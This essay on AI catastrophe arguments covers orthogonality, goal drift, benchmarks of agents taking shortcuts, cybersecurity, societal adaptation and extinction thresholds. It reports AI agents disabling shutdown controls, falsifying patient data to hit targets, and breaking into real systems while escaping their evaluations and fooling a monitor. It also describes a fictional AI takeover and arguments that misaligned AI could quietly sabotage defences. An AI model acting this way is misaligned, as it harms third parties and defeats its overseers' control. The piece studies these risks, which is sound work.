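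Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities raised to a higher level, including the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are ethical. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal.

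Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because a machine that can reflect on its goals might decide that paperclips are not worth making. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat any human player, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can do this would not also question its goal.

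They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, it can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances" but apparently can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They consider this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

Häggström (2021) replied two months after the paper appeared. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on the list without accepting it. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to answer no. It could judge whether another goal is better than its own only by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maximiser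 that considered preserving ecosystems instead would therefore ask which goal would lead to more paperclips.

A machine can discover by studying the world that a player can't win when switched off, because this is a fact about means. To judge that something matters more than winning, it needs a standard from somewhere else. This difference answers the charge of arbitrariness. Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but people have many competing desires and can use some of them to criticise the others.

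Häggström leaves one way out, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, but he thinks this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three conditions held, people might not survive. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

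Müller and Cannon also concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that such an AI would be a superintelligence.

### One agent with one fixed goal

Häggström's reply works only if the machine has a single final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind like this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. This makes the goal fixed by definition, and he admits that his reasoning has "a bit of circularity to it". His answer doesn't show whether real systems have such goals.

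He also describes a case in which a genuine paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser, and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser rewrites its goal to preserving ecosystems. In return, the more powerful AI offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it agrees. The goal is therefore least likely to change when no other agent is strong enough to bargain with the machine, so the story's assumption of one fixed goal partly depends on its assumption that there is only one agent.

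AI systems have become better at keeping to the goals people give them, but they don't hold those goals as a maximiser would. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found that every AI agent they tested drifted from its assigned goal to some degree in long tasks with competing pressures. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most newer agents told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits kept to the task under pressure. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not correct course.

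Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and his co-authors expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. They divide a model's error into bias, the mistakes it makes consistently, and variance, how much its answers differ between attempts. Variance divided by total error gives a score from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. A paperclip maximiser would score close to 0, because it would do the same wrong thing every time. In tests on science questions, programming and safety, errors became less consistent as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions.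 Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

Their results count against the story's single-minded machine, with two qualifications. The leading models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The researchers also believe the tasks rewarded more or less what people wanted. They warn that if training rewarded the wrong thing, which is close to the mistake Bostrom described in 2003, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improved.

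### Shortcuts to an assigned goal

A system can pursue a particular task too single-mindedly without having one lifelong goal. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that test whether a language model's answers include ideas such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to test a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at successive stages of training. The study focused particularly on reinforcement learning, which might be expected to encourage such ideas because it rewards a model for results.

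| Stage of training | Answers with such ideas |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

More training for results therefore did not steadily increase this reasoning. But the test covers only what a model writes, and at the peak the two AI judges agreed on just 55% of the answers.

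*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as agents on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to save the results of a computing job that was about to be shut down to cut costs. It could export the work and ask for an extension, or it could disable the shutdown controls. Across all the tasks, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure, which left agents no other way to succeed, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. A maximiser would take a shortcut whenever it expected to gain by it, but these agents usually didn't.

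Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents under more pressure in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, using 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable data errors, without evidence, and overwrote them. In the latest version of the benchmark, the share of runs with violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most of the 12 models. These rates come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

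Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. Seven of the eleven models that had broken rules called at least 82% of their own violations unethical. Müller and Cannon thought that anyone who assumed a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation would need good reasons. These judgements are one such reason, although the models made them only after acting.

The other finding is that the models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application that involved almost the same work. This makes them look less like maximisers, because a machine that pursued only its target would have cheated in both.

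### The Anthropic incidents

The closest real cases to the paperclip story so far come from tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three of them, and Anthropic's later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds a fourth and a fuller explanation. In each case, a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve secret information called a flag. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

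In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Nobody had told it to seek money, accounts or passwords, but it sought them as steps towards the flag, much as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict.

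Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value, but by September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Researchers restarted the run from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. A paperclip maximiser would have had no reason to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed the attack was allowed. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

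Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued goals beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Like the paperclip maximiser, the models did harm without malice while pursuing a narrow goal. But people had given them that goal, and it was complete once a model found the flag. The incidents also only partly fit Hägele's picture of inconsistent failure. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong target, which looks more like a consistent mistake than a random one.

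The finding of no concealment needs some qualification. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outsider would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer automated monitors would have missed the incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

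Such cases appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But when it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

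## Whether people and institutions can adapt fast enough

In the paperclip story people never get a chance to respond, while Fuller expects them to have time to get used to each change. The disagreement is largely about how fast AI systems gain abilities that could do great harm, compared with how fast people can invent, pay for, install and learn to use defences. Inventiveness doesn't help much if a good defence arrives two years after the attack it would have stopped.

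### The slow spread of new technology

The best-known argument that people will have time to adapt comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. It distinguishes four processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Invention can be sudden, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other three to take decades. They also think AI does most of its good and harm once people are using it, so sudden advances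 in AI methods would not cause a sudden rise in harm.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos made little difference to measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by electrifying the factories they already had. The gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

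Narayanan and Kapoor find the same slowness in AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier helped to list about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but then missed two thirds of real cases. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because engineers could not let them learn by crashing. People may also use AI for little of their work even when mistakes would do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working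 hours.

The essay also argues that a paperclip maximiser would be stopped early, because organisations make a system prove itself on less important decisions before they let it make important ones. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

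This is a good answer to a machine that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the kind that worries Yudkowsky, which could behave well in tests to win people's trust while having a different goal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. They point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help.

AI can also cause harm before an organisation adopts it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. None of the organisations that owned those systems had decided to let the models in.

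### The fastest adopters

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anybody. One study they cite found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

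Their forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI, and already apply their latest models to their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their evidence for slow adoption doesn't cover armed forces.

The figures for doctors and lawyers contradict Narayanan and Kapoor less than they seem to, because a doctor can start consulting a chatbot while the hospital keeps the same rules, staff and computers. This mixture may be harder to adapt to than uniformly slow or uniformly fast adoption, because individuals expose an organisation to new risks within months and the organisation takes years to write rules and install safeguards. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool will also be slow to replace an insecure network, so the slowness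 that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring delays defences too.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI research can go. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do a gradually larger share of AI research, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous growth, but replies that continuous growth can still be dangerously fast.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubled pace is much slower than Bostrom's takeoff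 in "a matter of days", but it would halve the time everyone outside the company has to prepare for a given advance.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and several others published AI 2027, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Unlike the paperclip story, it includes governments, rival companies and worried employees. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, while a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, tries to keep up. Each generation of agents helps to build the next, and during 2027 they move far beyond human ability. Signs then appear that the agents are misaligned, and the story splits into two endings.

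In one ending, the Americans slow down and switch to AI whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives. In the other, they race on, believing they have solved the problem. The AI wins the trust of the company's managers and the government, and a joint system called Consensus-1 replaces the American and Chinese ones. It covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides people are in the way, releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

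The race ending follows the same six steps as the argument behind the paperclip maximiser and adds institutions to them. People do respond, but they trust the wrong system, and it takes charge of the response.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the scenario's race ending underrates defence. He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will come so soon and whether it will be dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's stay roughly the same, although the scenario also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

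He works this out for the biological attack. Better air (filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light) might cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that the three measures together could reduce transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and concludes that no existing airborne disease could then spread, not even measles. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. His conclusion therefore depends on a reduction in the upper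 part of his range. It also depends on the three measures working independently, and an attacker could design a disease to get around them. Still, his argument doesn't require perfect protection. Sensors that detect unknown viruses would make an unnoticed worldwide infection much harder, and an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many bugs, but if everyone has one, software developers can find the bugs before they release the code. He also wants everyone to have a personal AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, to protect them from an AI that could talk them out of defending themselves.

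Buterin names three conditions for these defences to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by the leading AI. The leading AI must not be able to hack and disable every country's or city's defences at once. It also must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He thinks people can choose whether each condition is met, and that a world with several AI powers of similar strength is safer than one with a single leader, even one that seems well aligned.

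### Defences that the attacker builds

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, answered Buterin almost passage by passage. He shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI, agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and can imagine a messy war in place of the scenario's clean biological strike. But he argues that people could not have the personal defenders Buterin wants, because in the scenario's race ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If the first superintelligences are all misaligned and use their lead to absorb or ruin their competitors, there would be no friendly second-strongest AI to install the sensors and filters.

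The AI researcher Abram Demski put the problem more generally in the same discussion. In a world like that of AI 2027, AI systems would design the defences, and the best of these systems would be allied with one another. If a particular defence could stop them from taking over, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

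Tom Davidson, another researcher, was less pessimistic. He argued that an AI that held back good ideas might give itself away. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for 50 of their own, and become suspicious if the experts thought of something important that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and that OpenAI is not carrying most of them out. People don't treat this as proof of bad intent, he argued, because they disagree about which reforms it obviously should adopt. A misaligned AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would work. When Lukas Finnveden pressed him, Kokotajlo conceded that things would go differently if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on building defences.

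The sabotage argument is the strongest reply to Buterin, but it applies only if the best AI systems are misaligned and work together, and people rely on them to design, build and check defences. People can design air filters and ventilation without a superintelligence and can test whether they work. A society that installed them in advance would therefore keep some protection even if its AI systems later turned out to be misaligned. It could not be sure of the same protection from software that only an AI can understand.

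Yudkowsky said that he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions fed by AI conversations, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that after Covid-19, governments did not even shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences. Yudkowsky doubts that societies will bother to build the defences that Buterin shows are possible.

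### What a lag costs

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome, and he would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the leader. METR's measurements give a rough idea of how large a gap in capability such leads represent. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

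If defenders use AI that is *L* months behind the attacker's, they face systems whose time horizon is longer by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/3.6</sup>

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year contains about 3.3 doublings, which multiply to about 10 (2<sup>3.3</sup>). The table also includes the same calculation for a doubling time of seven months, the figure Buterin quoted in July 2025.

| Defenders' lag | Attacker's advantage if horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
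|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |

An institution that always adopts new AI a year late therefore falls further behind as AI progress speeds up, even if the institution is no slower than before. With a doubling every seven months, its defences would face systems about three times ahead, and with a doubling every 3.6 months, about ten times ahead. At the faster rate, it would have to adopt new AI within 3.6 months of the attacker to keep the gap to a factor of two.

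Attackers lag too, however, so *L* should be the difference between the two sides' lags. A criminal with a nine-month-old model who attacks a company with a year-old one is three months ahead, an advantage of about 1.8. In the paperclip story and in AI 2027's race ending, the attacker is the most advanced AI in the world, so it has no lag and *L* equals the defenders' full lag.

The estimate is fairly robust as a statement about task length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way would put the one-year factor between about 8 and 13, and the two-year factor between about 67 and 170. The horizons themselves were much less certain, but an error that changed every model's horizon by the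 same proportion would not affect these factors. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks.

### Why task length is not power

A system whose time horizon is ten times longer is not ten times as powerful, and may not even be ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples do not represent equal gains. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. We can say that one system completes longer tasks than another, but we have no agreed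 way to say how much better it is.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models most easily because computers can check the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models are improving on messier tasks too, but takeover and defence would both involve much work that computers can't check.

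Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how much power a system has. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, which depends on access, money, machinery and allies as well as skill. A system that can finish a hundred-hour programming task still cannot open a valve that isn't connected to a network unless it can persuade someone to open it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest giving AI systems only the permissions they need for a task, and building safeguards that automatically stop an operation when it crosses a set limit. They also make a separate claim that AI systems will not be much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

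Davidson thought a six-month lag would be tolerable because the physical infrastructure for either a takeover or a defence would take years to roll out. A tenfold advantage in task length does not make construction ten times faster. But a small advantage can be decisive if it lets an attacker find a flaw the defenders missed. The lag formula is therefore best read as a warning about how quickly defences go out of date, not as a prediction of who would win.

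### Cybersecurity in 2026

Computer security is currently the best test of these arguments, because attackers and defenders both use AI and neither has to build factories first. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could transform attack and defence within months. Martin reports that by late September software makers had issued security patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because defenders acted on a warning before a disaster forced them to.

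On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had combined automated tools that security professionals use to test defences with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access from illegal resellers. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. According to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

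Narayanan and Kapoor can claim this as support. They argue that defences against AI-assisted attacks should mostly be stronger versions of existing ones, and in autumn 2026 the existing defences were still sound. But the attacks succeeded against organisations that had not put them in place. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The knowledge and tools existed, but organisations were slow to buy, install and maintain the tools, and Fuller's examples of wartime invention don't cover that part of adaptation.

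David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He started from a security researcher's maxim that offence is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker can let an AI agent try a thousand things and lose little when most of them fail. But if a hospital's defensive agent wrongly disconnects the intensive care unit, it causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Managers therefore want to approve what the agent does, which takes time. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) still holds that defenders can do much to use such agents better.

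A result from a week after the November warning is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its builders had considered likely threats and had its security design reviewed. Earlier tests of this kind often contain planted weaknesses, but Zero Energy's builders left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

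The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than the designers intended. For the question of adaptation, it matters most that nobody was defending the network. The test shows that careful design alone was not enough to keep this model out, but it can't show how the model would have fared against a security team that noticed the intrusion after an hour and began to disconnect machines, let alone a team with an equally capable AI.

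The low price helps defenders as well as attackers. A company could pay $50 or a few hundred dollars each week to have such a model attack its network, then fix whatever the model found, much as Buterin, and Narayanan and Kapoor, recommend. It would need access to the model before attackers had it, and would need to make repairs quickly. After the test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

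The November and December findings are compatible because they concern attackers who lag behind the most advanced models by different amounts. The criminals the NCSC observed mostly relied on cheap models and old weaknesses, while the institute tested one of the most advanced models. Good security practice may stop far fewer attacks once attackers can cheaply get models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, and defenders have until then to prepare. Neither finding covers Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the defenders' own AI would be on the attacker's side. In the attacks the NCSC described, people chose the targets, and the defenders could trust their tools.

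### Research on societal adaptation

Researchers have begun to treat adaptation as something a society can plan. Governments and companies mostly try to reduce AI risk by controlling which systems exist and who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that this becomes harder as more developers learn to build such systems, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore turns to adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent.

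Bernardi and colleagues divide the possible measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, prosecuting hackers might deter the attempt, a well-maintained network might block it, and paper records and backups would limit the damage if it succeeded. They apply the scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and the loss of control to AI decision-makers. It goes further than Fuller's planning from the day after because most of the work is done before anything goes wrong, and specific people are given specific tasks. Remedies are the weakest part of the scheme against a paperclip maximiser, which would keep interfering with the repairs.

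Narayanan and Kapoor took up a similar idea in 2025 and made resilience their main recommendation for policy. They borrow a definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who call it the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and they sort the measures into four groups:

- strengthening institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for instance by putting more technical experts into government and making AI developers more open
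- preparing directly for harm, with early warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI
- spreading AI and its regulation more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

They think the first three groups make sense whatever AI turns out to be. The NCSC's experience suggests that preparation should also include money and deadlines for routine maintenance, since organisations in 2026 fell behind on measures that nobody disputed.

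In the fourth group, the choice of scenario changes the policy. If AI remains a normal technology, open models help defenders everywhere and prevent any one company from becoming a single point of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the same measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Buterin also wants capable AI to spread, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, but he doesn't want to speed up the most advanced research to achieve this. Kokotajlo agrees with him that hostility to open models carries risks. He still thinks the most powerful AI at any time must be aligned, because he doubts that societies can protect themselves well enough against one that isn't. He points out that people deal with murder by catching murderers rather than by expecting everyone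 to wear body armour.

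## Whether a catastrophe would leave survivors

Adaptation can help some people survive a disaster it fails to prevent, but in the paperclip story everyone dies. Fuller merely asserted that people cannot make anything that would kill everyone. In 2025 a team at RAND, where Kahn had worked, tested a similar claim.

### What RAND tested

The team's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, explains the reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. He writes that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, then looked for a counterexample.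 They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation or billions of deaths as extinction if anyone survived.

RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examined three threats that people often describe as existential. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The report could neither show that an engineered pandemic was likely to cause extinction nor rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them in some other way.

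The team concluded that people could survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving to the poles, but might not survive a deliberate release of far more potent greenhouse gases. According to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team could not say what part an AI would play.

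The study therefore gives Fuller less support than its hypothesis suggests. Numbers and dispersal were enough against nuclear weapons, but possibly not against the other two threats. RAND's firmest conclusion is conditional. In all three scenarios, extinction is implausible unless someone intends it, and even then they would face major obstacles. An AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
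2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He also thinks developers could plausibly create one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This approach is limited because three people considered three known threats, mostly one at a time. They acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several. A superintelligence might also find a method nobody on the team thought of.

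### How many survivors would be enough

The size of the world's population makes human extinction very hard to bring about. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 people alive, and one that killed 99.999% would leave 82,000.

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez studied the collapse of civilisation for the Forethought Foundation and judged how likely extinction would be within about a generation if a catastrophe killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of people. The 50% case assumes no damage to roads, power lines or the climate, while the other two assume serious damage to both infrastructure and climate.

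| Share of people who die | Survivors out of 8.2 billion | Rodriguez on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 820 million | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | somewhat under 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | over 50% |

Published estimates of the smallest population that could recover differ by a factor of more than 140. The lowest is 98, from Marin and Beluffi's *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018), which simulates a 6,300-year voyage to a planet orbiting another star. A crew of that size was enough if they followed strict rules about how many children to have and with whom. Marin told Euronews (2018) that the same program could calculate the prospects of survivors on Earth, but survivors of a catastrophe are unlikely to follow a breeding plan. Patrick Pester reported for Live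 Science that Marin's later work suggested 500 would be safer.

The highest estimate, 14,000, is also for a starship. The anthropologist Cameron Smith objects that minimums based only on genetics leave out real-world concerns. He told Pester that nobody wants an airliner to carry exactly enough fuel to reach the runway.

Other estimates fall in between. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* estimates that at least about 1,300 founders were needed to avoid extinction on Sahul, the ancient landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea. *Living on the edge*, a model of the Neanderthals' decline, counts a population as extinct below an assumed threshold of 5,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could revive the species, and Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* points out that genetic estimates don't account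 for whether a small group has the skills and labour to survive.

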